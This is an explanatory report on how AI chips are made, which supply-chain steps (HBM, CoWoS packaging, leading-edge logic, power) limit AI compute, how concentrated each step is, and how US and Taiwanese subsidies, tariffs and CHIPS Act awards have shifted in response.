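# Chip industrial policy, AI compute supply and government control over AI hardware

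## What goes into an AI chip, and who makes each part?

Chip industrial policy is the use of subsidies, tax credits, loans, state equity and tariffs to change where companies make computer chips. The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and China all use it, usually to move a stage of chip production into their own territory (onshoring). The policy matters for artificial intelligence because developers train and run AI models on large numbers of specialised processors called AI chips, whose computing power is known as compute.

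A subsidised factory may add to the world's supply of compute, or it may only replace one that a company would otherwise have built in another country. It may also change which government's law applies to the chips, and so who can decide where they go. Both effects depend a lot on what the factory makes, because no single factory makes a whole AI chip.

An AI chip consists of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the data the dies are working on. Advanced packaging joins them into one unit. *AI Chip Components*, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of who uses these parts, puts the 2025 cost of producing AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at roughly $53 billion, excluding servers, buildings and power.

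### From design to server

Nvidia's Rubin, which began shipping in 2026, is one example of an AI chip. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chip but owns no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers). It lays out the circuits with specialised software. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) finds that three firms hold 74% of the market for this software. The design has 336 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. Nvidia divides them between two logic dies because each die is about as large as a chipmaking machine can print at once.

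The design then goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for other companies. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre (3 nm) process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Nanometre figures once gave the size of features on the chip, but now they are just names for generations of process, with smaller numbers for newer generations. "Leading-edge" refers to the newest processes in volume production, which in 2026 are roughly 3 nm and below.

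TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the finished wafer into dies. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and the finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to OECD's *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's fabs, a fab needs EUV machines for 5 nm and smaller processes. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, so a government that pays for a leading-edge fab on its own soil still depends on ASML. Other supplies come from slightly more companies. By Akimitsu's figures, five firms sell 70% of all wafer-making equipment and five sell 90% of the blank wafers.

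Memory comes from different factories, largely in a different country. HBM starts as DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The manufacturer stacks DRAM dies vertically, and the stack later goes right beside the logic die so that data travels only a very short distance. Each Rubin chip has eight stacks of the current generation, HBM4, each with twelve DRAM dies, for a total of 96 dies and 288 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia gives a peak speed of 22 terabytes a second, enough to read the whole memory about 76 times a second. The speed matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) as it generates each piece of text.

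Three companies supply essentially all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts over 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s and attributes the bankruptcies since then to repeated booms and busts. According to the OECD, fabs in South Korea could process the equivalent of 4.58 million 8-inch wafers of DRAM and flash memory a month in September 2025. China was second with 2.37 million, and the United States was outside the top five.

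A fab built to make logic chips is of little use for making memory chips, and vice versa. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD's data that can make advanced logic (defined broadly as anything under 20 nm), 96% make nothing else. Of the 79 that can make DRAM or flash memory, more than 88% make only memory. Subsidising a logic fab therefore does not directly increase the supply of HBM.

Advanced packaging joins logic dies and memory stacks into a single unit. Nearly every major AI chip is packaged with TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process. TSMC places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the server. Several smaller industries support this stage, including substrate making and testing, and Nvidia has begun to pay for their expansion. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling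 AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes billion-dollar deals with six such suppliers for capacity that will arrive from 2027 through 2028. CNAS judged in May 2026 that logic wafers and memory were scarcer than packaging.

Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn build the finished chips into servers. Nvidia's main Rubin product is a rack the size of a large refrigerator, with 72 Rubin chips and 36 general-purpose processors. Tu (2026) reported in *Foxconn says Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI products remain on track for 2026* that in June Foxconn expected to ship the first products by the end of September. By the start of December Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. For this product alone, 1,000 racks a month require 72,000 Rubin chips and 576,000 stacks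 of HBM4, and those stacks contain nearly seven million DRAM dies.

### How concentrated each step is

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Take each firm's share of a market as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of four equal firms scores 2,500. US competition agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. TSMC has about 90% of the advanced packaging market, which gives a score of about 90 squared, or 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out the squares of small firms that the data group together, so this figure is a lower bound. Including them would add at most about 100 points, even if a single rival held the other 10%.

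Perhaps the easiest way to read Akimitsu's figures for July 2026 is to divide 10,000 by the index, which gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

| Market | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| HBM | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
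| EUV lithography | 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

So the companies that rent out compute face much more competition than the companies that make the parts. A high index does not prove market power, as economists have often warned, because a firm can win a large share by being efficient and because the index depends on how broadly the market is defined. Akimitsu replies that each of these manufacturing markets is a single production step with few or no substitutes. That seems right for EUV. People in this field call such a step a chokepoint, meaning a stage of production that very few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot work around.

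The main danger at a chokepoint is often a halt in supply rather than a higher price. If an input accounts for 1% of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by about 1%. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts and of which China produces about 99%. A chipmaker can absorb a higher gallium price, but it can't make those chips without gallium.

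The index counts firms, but governments mostly worry about where production happens. Akimitsu gives Taiwan 92% of leading-edge logic production, but that figure comes from a 2021 report by Khan and colleagues, which is too old to describe the industry now. In May 2026, CNAS estimated that TSMC fabricates roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and DW puts the company's share of the most advanced AI chips at over 90%. Both figures cover all of TSMC's production, including production outside Taiwan. TSMC's first fab in Arizona now makes 4 nm chips, so Taiwan's share must be a little lower than TSMC's if "most advanced" includes that process. The Arizona fab does not yet offer the 3 nm process that Rubin needs.

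Taiwan's share is smaller under broader definitions of an advanced chip. The research firm TrendForce estimated that Taiwan had nearly 80% of 2023 capacity for processes of about 7 nm and below, and 68% for 16 nm and below, according to Evertiq. TrendForce also put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including old processes, at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. These figures are all compatible, but a claim about "Taiwan's share of advanced chips" means little unless the speaker specifies the measure.

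### The policy tools

Governments have several ways to move these steps. A grant pays part of the cost of a plant. A tax credit refunds a fixed percentage of what a company spends. Every company that meets the rules gets it, so officials do not have to choose between projects. With state equity, the government receives shares in return for its money, as the US government did with Intel in 2025. Officials can also attach conditions to an award, such as a ban on expanding the recipient's advanced production in China. Tariffs instead make imported chips more expensive.

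A tariff can also serve as a threat. In January 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production in the United States, and that tariffs on Taiwan would otherwise probably rise to 100%. Taiwan's government called a move on that scale impossible, according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026). Taiwan did agree to a deal that, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, includes at least $250 billion of direct investment in the United States by Taiwanese companies, across chips, energy and AI, and at least $250 billion in credit guarantees from Taiwan for further investment.

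### Why governments can control compute at all

Compute governance means steering or limiting AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs. The usual argument that this is feasible comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The paper argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated.

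Large AI systems are detectable because of their size and power use. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. That is as much as tens of thousands of American homes use. Builders of such a site need permits and a large power connection. However, an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds the building still would not know which models run there.

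Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip busy with one user's work is also unavailable to everyone else. Neither is true of a published algorithm, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. According to Sastry and colleagues, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. It has a better chance with chips. Under export controls, a company needs a government licence before it may send listed goods or technology abroad, and customs officers can stop a shipment of servers.

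Compute can be measured because chips can be counted and each has a known speed. Nvidia rates its Rubin chip at up to 50 petaflops (50 quadrillion operations a second) for running models at low numerical precision, so a rack of 72 provides up to 3.6 quintillion operations a second. Lawmakers can therefore set a threshold in these units that inspectors can check, which isn't possible for the talent of a research team.

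The supply chain for AI chips is also concentrated. Sastry and colleagues point to TSMC's dependence on ASML, whose EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and to Nvidia's share of over 90% in the design of data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. This concentration strengthens the other three properties, since a government that can set terms for a few suppliers does not have to track down every buyer. Sastry and colleagues also mention a view that older lithography could replace EUV for high-end chips, with a significant loss of efficiency.

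They say a government could use this control over chips to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the compute to build it, and enforce rules by cutting off those who break them. They also acknowledge what could weaken this control. Better algorithms get the same results from less compute, some dangerous models may need very little compute, and restrictions give their targets a reason to build their own supply chain.

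A chip is detectable, excludable and countable wherever it is made, but supply-chain concentration depends on how many firms can do each step. Sastry and colleagues expected that this concentration might change. Industrial policy can change it, though not every subsidy does. A TSMC fab in Arizona is under American jurisdiction but doesn't add a supplier. Japan is backing a new company, Rapidus, to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido, and if Rapidus succeeds, buyers of leading-edge logic will have one more supplier.

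## Which part of chip production limits AI compute?

A new supplier of leading-edge logic adds to the world's compute only if chip designers are short of logic, and until recently other inputs were scarcer. Within chip production, advanced packaging was the main bottleneck from 2023 to early 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main bottleneck in 2025, and in 2026 HBM and leading-edge logic wafers were both bottlenecks.

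### The smallest input sets the output

Nobody can ship an AI chip without its memory, however many logic dies are in stock. Output therefore equals the smallest of the inputs:

AI chips built = min(L, P, H)

L is the number of chips that the supply of logic dies would allow, P is the number that packaging capacity would allow, and H is the number that the HBM supply would allow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is enough logic for 10 million AI chips, enough packaging for 8 million and enough HBM for 7 million. The industry builds 7 million. If a government paid for another logic fab, output would not rise. Adding HBM for one million more chips would raise output to 8 million, but further HBM would add nothing without more packaging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) likewise describes production as growing only as fast as its slowest link.

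The rule assumes that each chip needs a fixed amount of each component, but designers can change those amounts somewhat. By giving each chip seven stacks of HBM instead of eight, a designer could spread the memory for 7 million chips over 8 million. But each chip would then have an eighth less memory, so useful compute would grow by less than the number of chips. In practice, designers have been adding more memory to each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the 141 gigabytes of the older H200.

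### How Epoch AI measures the shortage

Suppliers do not publish how much of their output ends up in AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates this from chip sales. It first estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold in each quarter of 2024 and 2025, largely from company revenue. It then adds chips the companies had built but not sold, including 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20 chips stranded by US export controls in April 2025 (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). It also allows for the time between making the parts and selling the chip, about ten weeks for logic and eight for packaging and HBM.

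The next step converts chips into parts. For logic the formula is:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

The last term is there because a failed package ruins the good logic dies and HBM inside it.

Finally, Epoch AI calculates the parts used as a share of world supply. To estimate the supply of 3 nm wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, it divides TSMC's revenue from them, about $8 billion, by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, which gives 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of world capacity at these processes, so the world total is about 445,000. The assumed price could be off, but Epoch AI's counts of TSMC's 3 nm wafers for 2025 are only 4% to 13% above those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter.

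These are the results for the four designers together:

| Input | Share of world supply used, 2025 | Spending, 2024 | Spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3–5 nm) | about 10% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | about 90% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Other parts | no estimate | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

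HBM accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase in spending. Its share of the total rose from 55% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) show a steeper rise, from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Server buyers are paying for this. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's $190 billion capital spending outlook for fiscal 2026 includes about $25 billion for higher component prices.

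Other versions of the estimate put the logic share at 11% or 12%, which makes little difference. The two published figures for packaging differ more. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the four designers had used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, and in May it put their share at roughly 80% to 85%. The May figure describes the period after TSMC had expanded capacity. The quarterly share was 98% at the end of 2024 and 99% at the start of 2025, then 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three quarters.

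That still leaves 87% for the whole of 2025, and most of the remaining gap seems to come from measuring capacity over different months. The March estimate compared the year's chips with capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025, or 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The later figures imply about 640,000 wafers for the calendar year. If the four designers used about 560,000 wafers, that is 87% of 640,000 but 93% of 600,000, which is near the middle of the March range.

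A high share is only indirect evidence of a shortage. The 13% of packaging capacity that Epoch AI cannot assign may have been unused, or it may have gone to designers it does not track. Estimates for single quarters are also less reliable than those for full years. For example, the estimate that the four designers' share of HBM was 97% in the last quarter of 2025 depends on when Nvidia acquired the memory in its year-end inventory. The case for an HBM shortage is strong mainly because prices and suppliers' order books also indicate one.

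### From packaging to memory

According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. It is projected to reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. This expansion eased the packaging shortage but did not quite end it. CNAS notes that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of a lack of CoWoS capacity.

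HBM became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers used about 66% of the world's supply by value in 2024 and 90% in 2025, partly because each chip contained more memory and partly because Chinese buyers largely dropped out of the market. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls took effect. Other buyers' share of HBM then fell from 36% to 15% in a single quarter. The controls probably reduced the shortage for American designers for a few months, but by late 2025 the four designers were taking nearly all the HBM, so they could gain little more by outbidding other buyers. Customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines.

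Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests that memory supply is still very tight. In August, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported that manufacturers had finished much of the bargaining over 2027 output. *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份* (鲍) adds that the three big producers had allocated all their 2027 DRAM and HBM output, and that buyers typically get 60% to 70% of what they ask for.

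SK Hynix warned in October that the shortage could last through 2030. As a memory maker, it has an interest in saying so, and accounts of its order book differ. *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) describes the company as sold out through 2029. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) cites the company's earnings presentation, in which long-term agreements cover more than half of capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company's profits are less open to dispute. In the third quarter, it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of about 80%. Memory makers were losing money only three years earlier.

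### Why logic became scarce too

Leading-edge logic was in heavy use throughout 2024 and 2025, but AI chip designers could get more of it by outbidding other customers for TSMC's production slots. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment use the same wafers, and Apple alone probably bought more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together.

That option runs out quickly. The four designers more than doubled their spending on logic in 2025. At that pace, and with no new capacity, a 10% share would reach 20% after one year and 40% after two. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC's quarterly output of 3 nm wafers rose by about a third between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, but demand for that process also jumped because both Nvidia's Rubin and Google's latest chip use it. According to CNAS, TSMC used about 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025 and has been near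 or above 100% since late 2025, partly by putting off maintenance.

TSMC has since become less optimistic about when it will catch up. In April 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected supply to meet demand in 2027. By June he was saying "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Wei said on the same occasion that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

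Whether HBM or logic limits a company's compute depends on its supply contracts. A company that has secured plenty of HBM will run out of logic wafers first, and one with generous wafer contracts may run out of HBM. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer named memory as the bottleneck, while an executive at Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, named TSMC's production capacity. If the industry expanded only one of these inputs, the other would therefore soon limit production.

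### Why chipmakers were slow to expand

Chipmakers could see AI demand rising from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Yet TSMC and the major memory manufacturers invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. CNAS attributes this to their recent losses. Carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the COVID-19 pandemic, then could not get enough chips when sales recovered. Customers across the industry responded by ordering the same chips from several suppliers. Manufacturers mistook the inflated orders for real demand, built too much and lost money.

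Chipmakers risk more by overinvesting, which can bankrupt them as it has many memory makers, than by underinvesting and losing some sales. Wei has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. CNAS also reports that TSMC reserves capacity for steady customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, as insurance against an AI slump. This caution looks reasonable for each company, but it limited AI developers to the capacity a handful of firms had chosen to build a few years earlier. Firms are now investing heavily, but new fabs take years to open.

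Another problem with memory is that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. This is partly because the vertical wiring that connects HBM's stacked dies takes up space on almost every die. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* compares two SK Hynix products and finds that the standard DRAM stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and the HBM only 0.16. This difference in density accounts for a factor of about 1.85. The rest presumably comes from other losses, such as good dies thrown away when a stack fails.

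Moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore removes three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it adds. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the world smartphone market by 13% in 2026. The shortage affects AI companies too, because their servers also need ordinary DRAM. Meta has said it will keep some older data centres running longer because it cannot get new servers fast enough. Manufacturers cannot count on better technology to fill the gap, because improvements in how much memory fits on a wafer have stalled over the past decade.

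### How fast compute is growing

These shortages have not stopped growth. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The doubling time follows from the growth rate:

12 months × log 2 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 9 months

Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year, when Nvidia's H100 came onto the market. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

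Other published growth rates measure different things. Epoch AI's earlier figure of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 is for the total stock of compute and includes the 2023 surge. The stock can also grow at a different rate from new sales. In 2025 the stock tripled, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Compute can grow faster than the number of chips because each generation is more powerful. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips it shipped doubled. More powerful chips are part of the reason AI compute made at TSMC has kept multiplying while the company's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. TSMC has also diverted wafers from other products to AI chips, but it cannot keep doing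 so forever.

### Chips or electricity?

The smallest-input rule must also include the number of chips that data centres can power and cool, because a finished chip adds no compute until it is running. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so the 7 million chips in the earlier example need 7 gigawatts before cooling. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is expected to draw about a sixth of that, 1.2 gigawatts, at its peak (Gillett 2026, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*). Gillett argues that America has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to the right places.

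CNAS judged that power was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production overtook it in 2026. The two constraints are linked, because a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

By autumn 2026 some analysts thought power was about to become the tighter limit again. 卜, in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, reports Morgan Stanley's warning that the industry is already making more chips than it has room for. The bank expects that by 2028 American data centre developers will lack about a third of the power its forecast of chip sales would require. Half of the large data centre projects announced in 2026 had not started construction.

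TSMC disagreed a week later. It said it checks customers' orders against data centre construction, power supply and their finances, and that demand still exceeds supply after those checks. It had also sent a team to the United States to inspect progress. TSMC sells chips and so has reason to be upbeat, but it also stands to lose tens of billions of dollars if it builds fabs for data centres that never open.

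The two views can be reconciled because TSMC was talking about worldwide demand through 2027, while Morgan Stanley's shortfall is in the United States and peaks in 2028. Chips are probably the tighter limit now, and power could overtake them in the United States within about two years. The change could come abruptly, because the big cloud companies buy servers only months before a site opens and can cut orders quickly if construction slips. Investors seem to take the risk seriously. When SK Hynix reported its record profit, its shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because of worries about data centre construction.

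Even a power shortage would not end the demand for new chips. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so an owner with a fixed power supply can get more compute by replacing old chips with new ones. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, suggests this for companies waiting on new sites. The replacements would be the newest models, which need 3 nm wafers and the latest HBM.

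## How has AI demand changed what governments subsidise?

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, the law behind most US chip subsidies, in August 2022, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators were then worried about a chip shortage that had hit carmakers and medical equipment. The act provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, and most of the factory money went to logic fabs. AI companies have since run short first of packaging, then of memory, then of logic, and some commentators think US subsidies have shifted in response. Companies have moved into packaging. It is less clear that the federal government has, because it has cancelled most of its packaging research.

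### Where the money went

The Commerce Department made its first 40 factory awards between September 2024 and June 2025. About 59% of the grant money was for leading-edge logic and 20% for leading-edge memory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The table below adds up the individual awards in *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, and updates them to 2026 using GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

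| Purpose | Awarded | Paid out | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic fabs | $18.1 billion, plus $5 billion in loans | at least $7.3 billion | none known |
| Leading-edge memory fabs | $6.1 billion | no separate figure | none known |
| Packaging plants for AI chips | $1.35 billion, plus a $0.5 billion loan | at least $0.5 billion | none known |
| Other plants, and training | $5.6 billion | no separate figure | none known |
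| **All factory grants, April 2026** | **$31.2 billion** | **$13.1 billion** | **none known** |
| Packaging research | $1.4 billion | $11 million | $1.2 billion |
| National chip research centre and digital-twin institute | $6.6 billion | about $81 million | $6.6 billion |
| AI computing technology, July 2026 | none yet ($874 million proposed) | none | none |

The packaging row covers three plants: Amkor's in Arizona, Intel's in New Mexico and SK Hynix's planned HBM plant in Indiana. Together they received about 4% of the grants. GAO lists five more packaging and testing projects, but these mostly serve other markets, such as defence electronics and solar cells for spacecraft.

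The "at least" figures come from Intel, which has received its whole $7.865 billion award. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of Intel's shares in return for the funding and dropped the construction milestones Intel had not yet met. The award had included $500 million for advanced packaging in New Mexico. Commerce no longer requires progress reports on those milestones, so the payment does not show that Intel has finished the work. Other companies get their money only after they reach a milestone, so the low payments elsewhere mostly reflect plants still under construction.

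### Arizona dies, Taiwanese packaging

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes some of the logic dies for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. But TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines are in Taiwan, so it has had to send the dies there to join them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The flight adds little cost or delay, since dies are light and very valuable and a wafer spends months in the fab anyway. The larger problem was that Arizona's dies could add to the world's supply of AI chips only if Taiwan had spare packaging capacity, and in 2024 it had almost none. Anything that cut off Taiwan would also hold up chips whose logic dies were made in Arizona.

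Commerce's main attempt to close this gap was a grant to Amkor, a US packaging company. The department agreed preliminary terms in July 2024 and made a final award of up to $407 million that December. Between those dates, TSMC (2024) announced a memorandum of understanding to buy packaging and testing services at Amkor's planned plant in Peoria, near Phoenix.

Amkor's plant is intended to handle about 14,500 wafers and 3.7 million units a month, according to *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success*, published by NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the programme. The wafer figure is roughly 15% of the CoWoS capacity that analysts expect TSMC to have at the end of 2026. But much of Amkor's output probably won't be AI chips. If the two capacity figures describe the same production, each wafer would yield about 255 units. A standard wafer has room for only about 40 pairs of dies as large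 as Rubin's, even with no space left for HBM, so Amkor's figures fit much smaller chips, such as those in phones.

Amkor later moved the project to another site in Peoria, and the planned start of production slipped from 2027 to 2028. The city attributed the move to market demand and a larger project. The Congressional Research Service also cites a media report that residents feared industrial chemicals would get into the local water supply.

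In June 2026 Amkor and TSMC replaced their memorandum with a ten-year agreement. Amkor (2026) said that TSMC would buy advanced packaging and testing from it and that the two would expand capacity together. The announcement did not include volumes, prices or an opening date, so it is hard to tell how many AI chips the deal will add.

TSMC also plans two packaging plants in Arizona and had applied for a construction permit for the first by July 2026 (赵, *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*). That month, Taiwan's government approved a $20 billion transfer to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary for a wafer fab and a packaging plant (Han, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*, 2026). *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that on-site packaging is still part of the plan. Once a packaging plant opens, TSMC could make and package logic dies in one place,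 but the HBM would still have to come from elsewhere.

The table leaves out a 35% federal tax credit, which is probably the largest subsidy for these plants. Treasury rules allow it for packaging plants as well as fabs. If the whole $20 billion qualified, the credit would be worth $7 billion, about five times the combined grants for the three packaging plants. Companies must start construction by the end of 2026 to claim it. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). The deadline may have influenced the date.

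### Taiwan is expanding faster

Taiwan supports packaging mainly by preparing land for it in state-run science parks. In July 2026 the head of its science council said TSMC would build three more packaging plants in the second phase of the Chiayi Science Park (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park*, 2026). The new area covers about 90 hectares (Kuo, *Chiayi Science Park Phase 2 breaks ground for advanced packaging hub*, 2026), and the government expects to finish developing it in 2031.

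The first phase of the park started production in June 2026, but TSMC is still installing equipment and expects steady volumes only in 2027. Equipment makers think the site will begin with packaging for Apple and take on CoWoS later. So even in Taiwan, a new advanced packaging plant does not immediately increase the supply of AI chips.

The US grants look small next to TSMC's own plans. The company intends to raise CoWoS capacity by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would multiply it about nineteenfold. 赵 estimates that TSMC will spend $5.6 billion to $11.2 billion in 2026 on packaging, testing, lithography masks and similar items. That is four to eight times the grants for the three US packaging plants, and those grants cover several years of construction.

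Japan contributes to the American effort mostly through materials and equipment. US-JOINT, a consortium of 12 American and Japanese suppliers, develops new packaging methods, with cleanrooms and test lines for steps such as bonding and moulding. It could help packaging plants work better, but it will not package AI chips in volume.

### What happened to the research programme

In January 2021, before the CHIPS Act provided the money, Congress told the U.S. Department of Commerce to set up a packaging research programme. Four years later, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the department finalised $1.4 billion in awards. Absolics received $100 million to develop glass substrates, Applied Materials received the same amount to develop silicon substrates, and so did Arizona State University to develop a method that spreads a chip's connections over an area larger than the chip.

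The other $1.1 billion was for a pilot packaging line in Tempe, Arizona, where companies could test new methods before using them in volume. Natcast, a non-profit that the government had chosen to run a new national chip research centre, was to operate the line.

The Trump administration cancelled Natcast's entire $7.4 billion award in August 2025, a sum that appears to include the $1.1 billion. The Commerce Department said Natcast's creation had broken a federal law that bars agencies from setting up corporations without permission from Congress. Natcast laid off its staff and closed the next month. By then, $64.1 million had gone on leases and other costs that Commerce could not recover.

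The three smaller awards did little better. Commerce paid one recipient about $11.3 million for work up to April 2025, then stopped paying, and the recipient abandoned the work in February 2026. Commerce terminated another award in April 2026 before paying anything. In July officials were still deciding whether to amend or cancel the remaining two.

GAO criticised Commerce for dismantling the programme before it had planned a replacement, and warned that the delay could leave the United States dependent on foreign suppliers for longer. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations. Its policy may still produce a good packaging programme, but less than 1% of the $1.4 billion has reached researchers so far.

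### The $874 million for AI technology

Christopher Cytera, writing for the think tank CEPA, welcomes a shift in US policy. He says CHIPS Act money first went to fabs and now goes to the technologies that limit AI computing, such as packaging, memory and optical connections. His main evidence is a set of proposed awards worth $874 million. He argues that such money can achieve more at small companies working on a bottleneck than in an attempt to rebuild Taiwan's chip industry in America.

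The total and the individual sums match NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, published on 29 July 2026. GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million to put optical connections beside AI processors, and Kepler up to $245 million for a new kind of memory. Multibeam could receive $140 million for packaging technology that stacks and connects chips. The rest could go to Extropic ($75 million) for low-energy processors, Thintronics ($50 million) for insulating materials used in packaging, OBSIDIA ($34 million) for detecting counterfeit parts, and Aeluma ($30 million) for optical materials. CEPA's article leaves out Thintronics.

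The article rightly warns that these are letters of intent, which Commerce may change or drop after further checks. Its praise of the awards for avoiding permanent state ownership is less convincing, because Commerce will take a minority stake in every company. The money also cannot do much about current shortages, because all seven awards are for research and development. Kepler's memory is a possible future alternative to HBM, but AI companies need more HBM now.

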